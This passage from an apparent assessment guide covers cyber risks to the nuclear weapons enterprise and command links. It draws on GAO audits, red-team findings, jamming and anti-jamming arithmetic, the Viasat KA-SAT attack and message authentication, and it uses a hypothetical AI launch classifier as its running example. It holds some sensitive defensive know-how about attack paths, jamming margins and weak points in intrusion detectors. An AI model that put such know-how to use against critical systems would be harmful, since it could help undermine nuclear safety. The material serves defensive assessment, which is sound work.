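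Even this step is hard at the scale of a weapons complex. NNSA estimated that its eight laboratories and production sites might have hundreds of thousands of systems that run machinery or buildings, from fire suppression to printers that make polymer parts. The Kansas City plant alone had about 46,000 systems involved in designing and making weapon components, not counting those that run the building. GAO found that, as of May 2023, only the Nevada site had identified the systems that make up its most critical capability, assessed the risks to each and worked out how to address them. Los Alamos and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee had each finished assessing selected equipment. Four other sites had begun, and Sandia's start had been delayed.

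One such assessment can take up to a year, and Kansas City has 46,000 machines, so the sites have to group similar machines and start with those whose failure would matter most. NNSA did this by asking managers which capability was most critical to each site. The method is sensible, but an intruder may choose a lower-ranked machine if it connects to a higher-ranked one.

In 2023, NNSA had no count of the IT in the weapons themselves, although it had detailed information on every component. It had not yet formally defined what counted as nuclear weapons IT. An inventory goes out of date with the next delivery, and it usually lists what the buyer ordered, which may be a sealed unit with several small computers inside. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that program offices might not know which industrial control systems their weapons contained.

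Next, the assessor draws every path by which data enter or leave the system, including paths that exist for only an hour a year. The drawing should continue outward until it reaches an organization the system's owner does not control. The assessor then checks the drawing by recording traffic for some weeks and physically tracing the cables. These checks will probably reveal any permanent link missing from the drawing, but they will miss a contractor's annual visit unless someone also asks the maintenance crew or reads the visitor log.

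Experts and test officials told GAO in 2018 that programs had generally not understood the many ways information flowed in and out of their systems, though this might be improving. Maps of these flows also tend to stop at organizational boundaries. NNSA's definition covers the warhead or bomb but leaves out the parts of the delivery system that the Pentagon supplies. In 2021 NNSA found significant ambiguity about who was responsible for cyber risks in its modernization programs. The following year it brought together experts from its offices, the sites and the Pentagon for four exercises. They followed a fictional weapon through its life cycle to work out who was responsible for each risk. An assessor could do the same for the classifier in an afternoon by asking the satellite operator, the software developer and the watch center which of them would deal with a suspicious file on the link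 between them.

### Reviewing the design and the suppliers

The purpose of a design review is to find out what an intruder who controlled one part of a system could do to the others. Reviewers often work from a checklist of security controls, such as passwords, firewalls and limits on what each user may do. One weapon in the 2018 audit would have passed a check for user limits, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and take over the administrator's rights. Reviewers therefore need to trace how an attacker could move from one flaw to the next, since several small flaws in sequence can be worse than one large one.

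Testers also need an agreed model of the attacker to imitate, which the standard should supply. According to GAO, NNSA's exercises with a fictional weapon showed that the agency lacked realistic threat models for its weapons. By mid-2023, NNSA was preparing a threat model for outside review.

Suppliers need separate checks because the owner can't see into their networks. NNSA's sites rely on thousands of subcontractors, and it requires the contractors that run the sites to oversee the subcontractors' cybersecurity. Yet GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that three of the seven site contractors did not believe this was their contractual responsibility. In May 2021, criminals attacked one subcontractor, Sol Oriens, with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Press reports said invoices for NNSA contracts and descriptions of research projects appeared online.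 The company said it had no current indication that the attack involved classified or critical security information.

In the same audit, GAO scored NNSA on six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risk and writing a strategy for continuous monitoring. NNSA had fully implemented four of the six on its ordinary computers, and its contractors had fully implemented three. NNSA had fully implemented none on manufacturing and building equipment. For IT inside or in contact with weapons, it had carried out most of the practices but had no strategy for the threats specific to that equipment. GAO assessed whether NNSA was organized to manage the risk and did not attempt any intrusions.

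By October 2025, GAO had closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. Most depended on a revised NNSA directive of September 2024, which extends cybersecurity requirements to weapons and manufacturing equipment. Contractors must now monitor every subcontractor, and NNSA must consider how well they do so in its annual evaluations. These requirements make it clearer who is responsible. But GAO can close a recommendation once an agency has issued the right rules, so an assessor still has to ask for the monitoring results.

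Two intrusions reached the Department of Energy through products from large, established software companies, so a review of small subcontractors would not have caught them. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion program many federal agencies used to manage their networks. The breach began as early as January 2019, according to GAO, and became public in December 2020. The department said that month that the malicious software had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security work, including NNSA's. In July 2025, NNSA was among the victims of an attack that used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. The department said the attack had affected very few systems, partly because the department mostly used the cloud version, which did not have the flaw. Press reports mentioned no known theft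 of classified information.

In both cases, the victim itself described the damage within weeks. The accounts are plausible because NNSA keeps its business networks separate from its weapons work. But business networks hold staff lists, schedules and purchase orders, which can help a spy decide whom to approach and which supplier to attack next.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that, in a crisis, a false but credible claim to have planted malicious code in a weapon could do as much harm as the code itself. The weapon's owner would need a quick way to disprove the claim. For software, the best preparation is to keep a verified copy in a safe, so that technicians can compare it with the installed version bit by bit. A match proves only that nobody has changed the program since the copy was stored, so the comparison would not reveal a flaw already in the supplier's original. Altered chips are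 even harder to rule out, because inspecting a chip closely may destroy it.

### What red teams found

After the reviews, a red team attacks the system. The largest public body of evidence on such tests is still GAO's 2018 audit. The auditors read reports of tests that Pentagon teams carried out between 2012 and 2017 on major weapons in the later stages of development. Nearly all the programs tested had flaws that an adversary could use to defeat the mission.

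The testers rarely needed advanced methods. Two people got into one weapon system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial software with its default passwords, which testers looked up online. One team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate what the system did. Another displayed instructions for users to insert two quarters to continue. Some equipment was so fragile that a routine scan shut down parts of it, and one test had to stop for safety reasons.

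The operators' failure to notice intrusions was arguably worse. One team worked for several weeks without being detected. Another deliberately made its activity easy to detect and still went unnoticed. Where an intrusion alarm did work, it was always red, so the operators had stopped looking at it. In one test the team kept restarting the system, but the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but nobody read the logs. When operators did react, one team easily got around their countermeasures, and another system needed outside help to recover.

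GAO did not name the weapons, so the public cannot tell whether any were nuclear. It also warned that developers might have repaired the flaws before the weapons entered service. The audit is therefore evidence of how the Pentagon built weapons in those years, but it does not show how likely a particular nuclear system is to have such a flaw today.

Some program officials thought the tests were unfair because the red teams received design information that an enemy would not have. The testers and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy has no deadline and far more money. For a nuclear component, their argument is the better one, because a foreign intelligence service can spend years obtaining the same drawings. The officials' objection does apply to the speeds, since a break-in that took an hour with the drawings might take an outsider months without them. One test official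 raised a related objection about the nine-second password, saying that a few seconds or a few days make no difference to an attacker who can wait for years.

The tests also missed a great deal. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally did not test industrial controllers. The tests did not cover counterfeit parts. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to test. A report that lists only one vulnerability may therefore reflect a secure system or a limited test, and readers cannot tell which without knowing how long the test lasted, what the testers were allowed to attack and how skilled an attacker they imitated.

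Comparing the findings of two independent red teams can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the classifier's software and the other finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found about a third of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. For software, the estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap. The estimate is also no help in judging whether an expert has hidden a flaw on purpose.

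### Fixing, retesting and the flaws still open

Testing improves security only if programs repair the flaws it finds. In the 2018 audit, one red team retested a weapon in which an earlier assessment had found 20 vulnerabilities. The program had corrected only one, and the team used the others to take control. Officials said they had a solution but had not implemented it, which they blamed on the contractor. In another weapon, testers exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had already identified.

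A retest should repeat the original attack on the installed equipment rather than rely on a form stating that the contractor has made the repair. It should also check that the repair has not broken something else. A retest usually covers only the known flaws, so it will not find a new one that the repair introduced unless the testers search more widely.

A known flaw stays open until it is repaired. If people find flaws at a steady rate, the average number open equals the number found per day multiplied by the days each repair takes. For example, if testers find six flaws a year in the classifier's software and each takes 60 days to fix, about one flaw is open on average (6 × 60 / 365). If they find sixty a year, the average is about ten.

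| Flaws found a year | Days to fix each | Average number open | Share of time with none open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 1 | 37% |
| 60 | 60 | 10 | About half an hour a year |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 | 180 | 3 | 5% |

The last column assumes that discoveries come at random moments and that work on each one starts immediately. With an average of one open flaw, the system has at least one known weakness 63 percent of the time. The assumption that work starts immediately is generous. If a single team had to work on flaws one at a time for the full 60 days each, it could fix only about six a year, so sixty discoveries a year would add 54 flaws to its backlog annually.

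Sixty days may also be optimistic for a weapon. Officials in one program told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that full testing could take months. Some weapons receive patches only when they return to particular locations. Staff shortages could add to these delays. In GAO's 2026 review of 104 costly weapon programs, most of the programs asked about staffing reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing people who had left.

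### AI that looks for flaws

AI programs can now search code for exploitable flaws much faster than people can read it, so a jump from six discoveries a year to sixty is no longer a strange assumption. The extra 54 flaws were already in the software, so finding them does not make it any worse, but the danger is that an enemy can run a similar search.

The owner can search for flaws before the system enters service, using the source code, the design documents and a test copy. An enemy may have none of these for a nuclear component, but anyone can search the public libraries that the classifier uses. When a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can also study the change to learn what was wrong, then look for customers who have not installed it yet. This makes a weapon an obvious target if its patches are installed months late.

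An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Suppose the software contains 100 flaws and the owner finds and fixes 60. If an attacker independently finds 10 of the original 100, the chance that the owner has fixed all 10 is about one in 230. Even if the owner fixes 95, the attacker has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one that remains unfixed. These odds assume that the two searches are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches and acts first. The owner should therefore run the best available tools before delivery and repeat the search whenever better ones appear.

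AI can also write repairs, but this may help only a little. If writing a repair takes 5 of the 60 days and testing and installing it takes the other 55, an AI program that wrote the repair instantly would cut the average number of open flaws only from ten to nine. To get back to one, the owner would have to finish the whole process in six days, including the safety checks that surety rules require. Doing those checks ten times faster could let through errors worse than the flaws being repaired.

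An owner who can't repair flaws faster can reduce what each one exposes. Removing unused functions eliminates the flaws in them without a patch. The owner can also put the remaining flaws behind barriers and first repair those that an intruder could reach from outside. If only 6 of the 60 flaws are reachable, the queue that matters is back to about one, provided the map of connections is right.

Defenders also use machine learning to detect intruders already inside a network, and in 2020 the Navy planned to do this for its nuclear communications. Typically, such a program learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs. This might work better on nuclear networks than on office networks, because machines on nuclear networks exchange similar, tightly formatted messages day after day, so an odd one stands out.

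False alarms are still a serious problem. If the classifier's network recorded a million events a day and the program wrongly flagged one in 10,000, officers would get 100 false alarms daily and would soon ignore them, like the alarm that was always red. If an intruder was present during training, the program may also have learned to classify the intruder's activity as normal. The program needs access to the whole network to monitor it, which makes it a valuable target for intruders, so it needs the same assessment as the components it protects.

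### Does old equipment protect the arsenal?

Some people think the best defense against intrusion is to keep the old machines. NNSA officials have made the most careful argument for this, though only about the weapons themselves. They told GAO that preliminary reviews of older designs, such as the W78 warhead on some land-based missiles, had found little IT at risk. Parts that contain no software give an intruder none to rewrite. Stoutland also wants governments to consider "non-digital, non-hackable systems" where the consequences of failure are extreme. In 2018, he and Pitts-Kiefer could find no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system.

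That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state might not detect an intruder in its nuclear systems, and if it did, it would have good reasons to keep quiet. NNSA's reviews are also limited. They were preliminary, officials were still documenting the results, and they dealt with the weapons, which are only a small part of the nuclear enterprise. Even a warhead with almost no software depends on factories and test equipment that use a lot of it. Test data help NNSA certify that weapons are reliable, so an intruder who altered test equipment could get a faulty part approved without touching a warhead.

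Unlike old mechanical parts, old computers can be vulnerable to intrusion. Many industrial controllers have no built-in security controls because they date from a time when designers assumed that everyone on the network was trustworthy. Owners of old systems are often reluctant to let red teams test them for fear of disrupting operations, and some weapons entered service before the Pentagon emphasized such tests. Even experts may struggle to inspect old systems, because the original engineers have retired and the makers no longer release fixes. Frequent breakdowns also help intruders hide, as the red team that repeatedly restarted a weapon found.

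People disagree partly because they have different equipment in mind. The argument that age protects equipment from intrusion is strong for the simple parts inside a warhead, but much weaker for the communications and support systems, where old computers have gained new connections over the decades.

Minuteman III may have to run alongside its replacement, Sentinel, for many years, across more than 600 facilities in five states. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reports that the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of this transition when GAO reviewed it in 2025. Connecting a secure new system to an insecure old one puts the new one at risk, as the 2018 audit pointed out. But the Air Force is restructuring the Sentinel program and the software design is still open, so it can decide which connections to leave out,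 which will be much harder once the missiles are in their silos.

An assessor can settle much of the argument about how isolated a particular system is by checking what crossed its air gap in the past year. The maintenance log should list each laptop, update disk, replacement part and visitor. If the crew can't produce such a log, nobody knows how isolated the system is.

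## Testing access under jamming and denial of service

An enemy can make the example classifier useless by cutting off its data, even if the program has passed every check against intrusion. An enemy can also cut off orders this way, which threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

### Four ways to lose a link

Jamming buries a radio signal in interference and usually leaves the equipment unharmed. Flooding blocks access to a computer by sending it more traffic than it can handle, and an intruder can also block access by disabling network equipment from inside. Ordinary faults include worn parts, wrong settings and failed updates.

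Physical damage covers cut cables, bombed ground stations and the effects of nuclear explosions on radio. *Bolstering NC3 Emergency Backup Communications* (Groover and Fielden, 2024) lists these effects as lost radio contact, disrupted data streams, and equipment destroyed by electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives damaging currents through circuits. An explosion at high altitude also disturbs the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. This makes signals passing through it flicker in strength, so the link between a satellite and a receiver can fail even when both survive.

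| Cause | What may give it away | What restores the link |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise rises at the receiver, and neighbors on the same frequencies have trouble too | The jammer stops, moves away or is destroyed |
| Flooded or disabled network | Traffic surges, or machines drop off in large numbers | Engineers block the traffic or replace the machines |
| Physical damage | Links of different kinds fail in one area | Crews repair the damage or route around it |
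| Ordinary fault | One site or one type of part often fails first | Crews isolate and replace the part |

All four look the same at first to the officer at the screen, because in each case the data stop. The clues in the table take time to collect, and she may need the broken network to collect them. For example, she cannot find out whether neighboring stations have the same trouble if she cannot contact them.

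### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to the Pentagon press service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The missiles made up a ninth of the American land-based force (*Pentagon: Equipment outage at Wyoming nuke site*, Star-Advertiser).

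Five underground control centers shared the network and took turns querying the missiles' status. When one center began transmitting in the wrong time slot, the queries collided. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. An ordinary fault had produced the symptoms of a flooding attack. The crews eventually isolated the problem and switched control of all 50 missiles to one center, which would normally control ten.

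The explanation changed over the following days. Early press reports, repeated in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), blamed a power failure, but officials denied this. Investigators later suspected a faulty circuit board. *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reported that the same type of part had failed at two other control centers in the late 1990s. A 2020 Chatham House study of NATO's command networks cites reports that routine vibration and heat had dislodged a circuit card.

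The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the fault, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to reach the United States. Security forces then took several hours to inspect all 50 sites. If the same fault had coincided with a warning of attack, the president would have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew whether an enemy had caused it. Chatham House warns that such an incident could lead to a dangerous response when tensions are high. Tracing a cyberattack to its source usually takes weeks, according to Dunnmon's (2017) chapter in *Project on Nuclear Issues*, and an attacker has strong reason to make the damage look like a worn-out part.

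The Air Force said that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, because an airborne control center could have taken over. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, told a panel that the incident was "a big deal" whatever the administration said, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as seeing a very serious reliability issue. The Air Force's claim covered only the ability to carry out a launch order, which the backup may well have allowed, though nobody had to try it that morning. The crews had also lost reliable information about the state of the missiles, so guards had to check them in person, and the "never" half of the requirement depended on fences and locks until they finished.

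### How protected links resist jamming

Engineers compare the strength of radio signals in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A signal 20 dB stronger than another is 100 times as strong, and one 40 dB stronger is 10,000 times as strong. At the receiver, a nearby jammer's signal can easily be that much stronger than a distant satellite's, so a protected link has to keep working despite the stronger jamming signal.

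In one method, the transmitter combines the message with a fast secret code that spreads it thinly over a much wider band than it needs. The receiver uses the same code to compress the message back into a narrow band. This step also spreads the jammer's energy across the wide band, so little of it falls within the message's band.

Frequency hopping gains a similar advantage by switching between channels in a secret order. A jammer that covers every channel has to divide its power among them. If it concentrates on a few, it disrupts only the hops that land on them, and error-correcting codes can recover the lost data. *Low Earth Orbit Satellite Security and Reliability* (2022) describes the fastest systems, in which the signal hops several times within a single symbol, the smallest unit of the message. Directional antennas help by receiving mainly from the satellite's direction and very little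 from the jammer's. The survey *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) cites an experimental antenna array that weakened a jammer's signal by up to 38 dB.

Engineers call the benefit of spreading the processing gain. It is roughly the width of the band divided by the data rate. The ITU (1994), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, notes that the improvement stays constant even when the interference is stronger than the signal. The receiver cannot use all of the gain, because the message must still stand out from the noise by some minimum amount and the equipment loses a little. The textbook *EW 102* calls the remainder the jamming margin:

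jamming margin = processing gain − required signal-to-noise ratio − system losses (all in decibels)

Suppose a link sends 100 bits a second over a 10 MHz band. The ratio of bandwidth to data rate is 100,000, which gives a gain of 50 dB. If the receiver needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and losses are negligible, the margin is 40 dB, so the link works until the jamming at the receiver is 10,000 times stronger than the signal. At 10,000 bits a second, the gain falls to 30 dB and the margin to 20 dB, so jamming 100 times stronger than the signal is enough to block the link.

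The table compares two things a commander might want to send: a 200-character order and a 5-megabyte batch of infrared readings for the classifier.

| Bits a second | Jamming margin | Time to send the order | Time to send the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 dB | 16 seconds | 4.6 days |
| 10,000 | 20 dB | Under 1 second | 67 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0 dB | Under 1 second | 40 seconds |

Short emergency messages can therefore get through jamming that cuts off software that needs more data. The order is still usable at the slowest rate, while the readings are useful only at the rate with no margin. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer that has to come within 10 km to break the slowest link could break the middle one from 100 km, given a clear line of sight.

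This affects where the developers should put the classifier. If it runs at the watch center, every reading has to cross the long link from the ground station. If it runs at the ground station, only the alert has to cross, and a score with a time and a position might take 200 bits, or two seconds at the slowest rate. But the officers would then get a score without the raw readings they need to check it. The signal from the satellite to the ground station would remain exposed to jamming wherever the classifier runs.

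The formula assumes that the jammer does not know the secret code. An enemy who has stolen the code can send interference that the receiver gathers along with the message, which removes the gain. An assessor should therefore ask who holds the codes and how quickly the operators can change them.

### Satellite navigation in 2025 and 2026

The best current evidence on jamming comes from satellite navigation, which is much easier to jam than a protected military link. GPS signals are also spread, and *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* puts the gain at 43 dB for the civilian code and 52 dB for the military one. But the satellites are about 20,000 km up, so the signal from a transmitter of the same power 10 km from the receiver would arrive about 4 million times (66 dB) stronger, which is more than either code can overcome without help from the antenna.

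The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, measures the effect of GPS interference from data that aircraft record automatically. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counted 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise. Airlines' reports of jamming grew by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to an IATA announcement (2026), while recorded losses grew by 43 percent. Crews may have become more willing to report jamming. Reports of spoofed signals rose by 193 percent.

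Local trends differ. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 1,276 in 2025 and 848 in the first ten months of 2026, the last figure down 27.7 percent from a year earlier, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). In the Gulf, where war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, an expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

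The 970 ships can't all have been passing through the strait. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, shows only about 1,450 full transits between the end of February and early August, so the 970 probably include ships anchored or sailing nearby. UKMTO also found that reports of interference in August were below their March peak, but in late September the Joint Maritime Information Center, JMIC (2026), still described the interference in the Gulf as recurring.

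Even in peacetime, it is hard to find out who is responsible for jamming. *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (ioplus, 2026) reports that about fifty aircraft had GPS trouble for some twenty minutes in November 2026. Seven bound for Schiphol reported the problem and landed safely using other navigation equipment. Air traffic controllers thought jamming was likely. One analysis pointed to a spot in the North Sea where six Russian-flagged ships were sailing, but nobody had established that any of them was the source.

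This evidence shows that states will jam for years, in peace as well as war, and that well-prepared users can carry on. The airliners had other ways of navigating, but armies may be less well placed. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the same hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, and he did not think that soldiers using maps and compasses instead would be efficient. None of this shows that an enemy could block a launch order, which does not travel over GPS.

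Losing GPS could also disrupt nuclear links by letting their clocks drift. The two ends of a frequency-hopping link must change channel at the same time, and many networks take their time from GPS. Suppose a link hops 1,000 times a second and, without GPS, its two clocks drift apart by one part in a billion. After a day they differ by 86 millionths of a second, and the link still works. After about six days they are half a hop apart and the link begins to fail, so a test that switched off GPS for an afternoon would miss the problem.

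### Backup links that fail together

Designers protect against the loss of one link by adding others. Suppose an order can travel by three independent paths, each unavailable 10 percent of the time. All three are unavailable together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose a common-cause failure, such as the loss of a shared clock or power supply, disables all three at once 5 percent of the time. Contact is then lost completely about 5.1 percent of the time (5 percent plus 0.1 percent of the remaining 95 percent), which is about fifty times as often as before.

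| Number of paths | No order gets through, if the paths are independent | With the 5% common-cause event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Adding a fourth path would hardly change the result, while halving the probability of the common-cause event would lower the result to 2.6 percent. Funding tends to go to the fourth path because a contractor can deliver a new radio and a general can inspect it.

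The Warren incident was a common-cause failure, in which 50 missiles lost contact together because they shared a network. Noonan recalled that in 300 day-long shifts he had seen contact with a single missile fail three or four times. Even if each missile lost contact on one day in a hundred, 50 missiles failing independently would all lose contact on the same day only once in 10¹⁰⁰ days.

An assessor finds shared weaknesses by tracing each path to where it meets another. Two cables from different companies may run through the same tunnel, and two satellites may depend on one ground station. The 5 percent joint failure rate is much harder to measure. By the rule of three, sixty independent trials without a joint failure would support only the claim that joint failures occur less than 5 percent of the time. The trials would also not account for an enemy who has studied all three paths and intends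 to block them in the same minute.

### The attack on Viasat

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that they did this without jamming the signal or tampering with the satellite.

Shortly after 3 a.m. UTC, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic. As engineers forced the malicious modems offline, others took their place. Around the same time the number of working modems started to fall, and between about 4:15 and 5:00 large numbers across Europe dropped off. The attackers had caused these losses by entering the network that managed the service and sending the modems genuine management commands, which overwrote part of their memory. At first the flood could have explained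 the losses, because it had made it hard for modems to stay connected. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that a Viasat executive had revealed for the first time a second line of attack, which relied on detailed technical knowledge of the system.

The damage spread far beyond Ukraine. The Record reported that 5,800 wind turbines in Germany malfunctioned. The network was largely stable again within hours, but many customers waited much longer for service, and five weeks later Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

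Accounts differ on how far the attack achieved its military purpose. Viasat says the government users it managed directly were unaffected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's military intelligence agency and says it caused a loss of military communications. Both accounts can be true if Ukrainian forces used the consumer service, which Viasat sold through distributors.

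The attack is relevant to nuclear links because of its method. It came through the ground network that managed the modems, so the jamming margin offered no protection. That network could reach every modem, which made it a common cause of failure for the whole service. But this was a consumer network, and the attackers got in through misconfigured remote-access equipment. The attack does not show that they could have done the same to a military network with separate management and fewer, better-guarded terminals.

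### Commercial satellites as a backup

The strongest argument for using commercial satellites as a backup is that they may not share the weakness that makes the other paths fail together. The three paths all fail at once 5.1 percent of the time. Adding a commercial link that is unavailable 30 percent of the time, three times as often as each of the others, cuts the chance of losing every path to about 1.5 percent if the shared weakness does not affect it. A fourth path of the original kind would help far less.

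Commercial networks can use other satellites, frequencies and ground stations, so an enemy trying to cut off all communications would have to attack many companies at once. The attack on KA-SAT did not affect Viasat's other networks. The military is already involved with these companies. Groover and Fielden point out that "government" satellites rely heavily on commercial infrastructure and services.

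That last point also weakens the case, because a commercial backup may depend on the same companies as the main link. Security is another worry. Dunnmon cites a 2014 study that found exploitable flaws, such as built-in passwords and backdoors, in widely used satellite equipment, including that of Iridium and Inmarsat. Those flaws may no longer exist, but intruders still target satellite companies. In 2025 Viasat confirmed unauthorized access to its systems after a report that it was among the victims of a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies, according to Space Security Sentinel's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned* (2025).

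Commercial operators also sell high data rates, which leave little margin against jamming. Many newer networks use low orbits, and Groover and Fielden say that nuclear explosions affect satellites there more than those in geostationary orbit. Sharing a satellite with ordinary military traffic adds to the danger of entanglement.

Groover and Fielden would rather rely on high-frequency (HF) radio, which reaches beyond the horizon without a satellite. They claim it is among the very few systems that would work after nuclear explosions. Both consult for industry or government in this field. Their claim needs testing because long-distance HF signals bounce off the ionosphere, which such explosions disturb. They say HF can carry only about 256,000 bits a second, so they want an AI program to choose which data to send. If the program held back the wrong message, it would itself deny access.

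On this evidence, a commercial link is worth having for short messages that the receiver can authenticate. The assessor should not count it as an independent path until someone has traced its ground stations, clocks and suppliers. It is a poor choice for carrying raw data that the classifier cannot work without, because under jamming the link will first lose the high data rate that makes it attractive.

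### What a test should measure

Testers should first measure how long a message takes from when someone sends it until the receiver accepts it as genuine. The average time can mislead: if jamming lets through half of all attempts and each attempt takes 16 seconds, delivery takes 32 seconds on average, but a 99.9 percent chance of success requires ten attempts, or 160 seconds. The standard should therefore set a delay that no more than one message in a thousand may exceed, and testers should increase the interference in steps until the link no longer meets that standard.

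Engineers can rarely test resistance to jamming in the open air, because their jamming would disturb other users. Instead, they often feed interference into the receiver through a cable. This tests the signal spreading and error correction but bypasses the antenna, which needs its own test in a shielded chamber. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962, so engineers have to rely on simulators, models and old records to test resistance to nuclear effects. Those results deserve less confidence than the jamming results.

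Next, the testers should cut off the data and watch how the system and its operators respond. They should test sudden, gradual and intermittent losses, on one path and on two at once. A program may handle a complete loss correctly but still malfunction when every third reading is missing. The operators should not know in advance when the loss will happen or what will cause it. The testers can then measure how long the operators take to notice the loss, switch to a backup and identify the cause, and how often they identify the wrong cause.

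Tests need to measure recovery separately, because the effects of jamming can outlast the jamming. IATA analysed about 370,000 flights and found a significant number of cases in which aircraft receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. Military receivers may recover faster than those on airliners, but a system that took half an hour to recover would be useless for most of a missile's flight, even if it met every other requirement.

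A backlog can delay recovery further. Suppose the classifier's feed stops for ten minutes while the satellite stores its readings, and the ground computer can process data 25 percent faster than it normally arrives. If the computer works through the stored readings in order, it needs 40 minutes to catch up, and throughout that time the officers see old detections as if they were new. The computer should process the newest readings first and mark the rest as late.

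### When the classifier's feed stops

The classifier's display must never make missing data look like an absence of launches. If the screen shows only alerts, it looks the same when there are no launches as when there are no data. The screen should therefore always show the time of the last good reading from each satellite and change visibly when that reading is too old.

To detect a cut in the link, the ground station can send a short authenticated signal every second, and the screen can show a warning after three in a row go missing. If stray interference destroys one signal in a hundred at random, this will produce a false warning about once every 12 days. Warning after two missing signals would catch a cut one second sooner but produce a false warning about every three hours, and officers would learn to ignore it. Real interference comes in bursts, so the developers should use recordings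 of the actual link to decide how many missing signals trigger a warning.

When the feed stops, the classifier should stop scoring rather than repeat its last score or estimate the missing readings. If only some of the readings arrive, it should report "not enough data" below a fixed minimum, because a program trained on complete detections may give a confident score to an incomplete one. It also should not raise a launch alert merely because the data have stopped. An enemy might well blind the satellites before attacking, but a loose circuit card could blind them too, and the classifier cannot distinguish between the two causes.

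That judgment belongs to the officers, who can compare the gap with other satellites and, later, with radar. Dunnmon notes that watch crews generally have about three minutes to first distinguish a launch from something harmless. A drill should therefore establish beforehand whom they call and what they report. They should report that the sensor is blind and since when, and give a cause only if someone has confirmed it.

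## Testing against corrupted and spoofed information

Watch officers can tell that a blank screen is useless, but false detections are harder to deal with because they look like real ones. An assessor who has tested how the example classifier behaves when it gets no data must also test how it behaves when it gets false data that are complete and on time.

### Three causes of a false picture

A fault can corrupt data accidentally, for example when a worn-out chip changes a digit. An attacker can alter genuine data, perhaps by changing the recorded location of a real forest fire to that of a missile field. An attacker can also fake the source of data, for example by sending readings that seem to come from a satellite. Unal and Lewis list the first kind of attack as data manipulation and the second as cyber spoofing.

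All three show the officer the same alert, a launch with a score of 0.97. The differences appear only over time. Faults often produce nonsensical readings at random times. An attacker can make false readings agree with one another and send them when people are most likely to believe them.

Designers have four main defences, and each has its own blind spot.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
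|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Altered messages and invented senders | False data that entered before the sender protected the message |
| Plausibility checks | Readings that no real launch would produce | False readings that resemble a real launch |
| Independent kinds of sensor | Errors in one sensor or its data path | Anything that affects both |
| Human confirmation | Errors that someone can spot using other data | Errors in data that everyone shares |

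### Message authentication

To authenticate a message, the sender combines it with a secret key in a formula and attaches the result, a short string called a tag. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Changing a single digit changes the tag unpredictably, so an attacker without the key can only guess. With a 64-bit tag, a guess has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of being right. On a jammed link that carries 100 bits a second, sending the tag adds about 0.6 seconds.

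An ordinary checksum looks similar but protects only against faults. Its formula is public and uses no key, so an attacker who alters a message can calculate a new checksum to match.

An attacker might also record a genuine launch message and send it again later. The tag would still be correct, so the sender includes a running number in each message, and the receiver rejects any number it has already seen.

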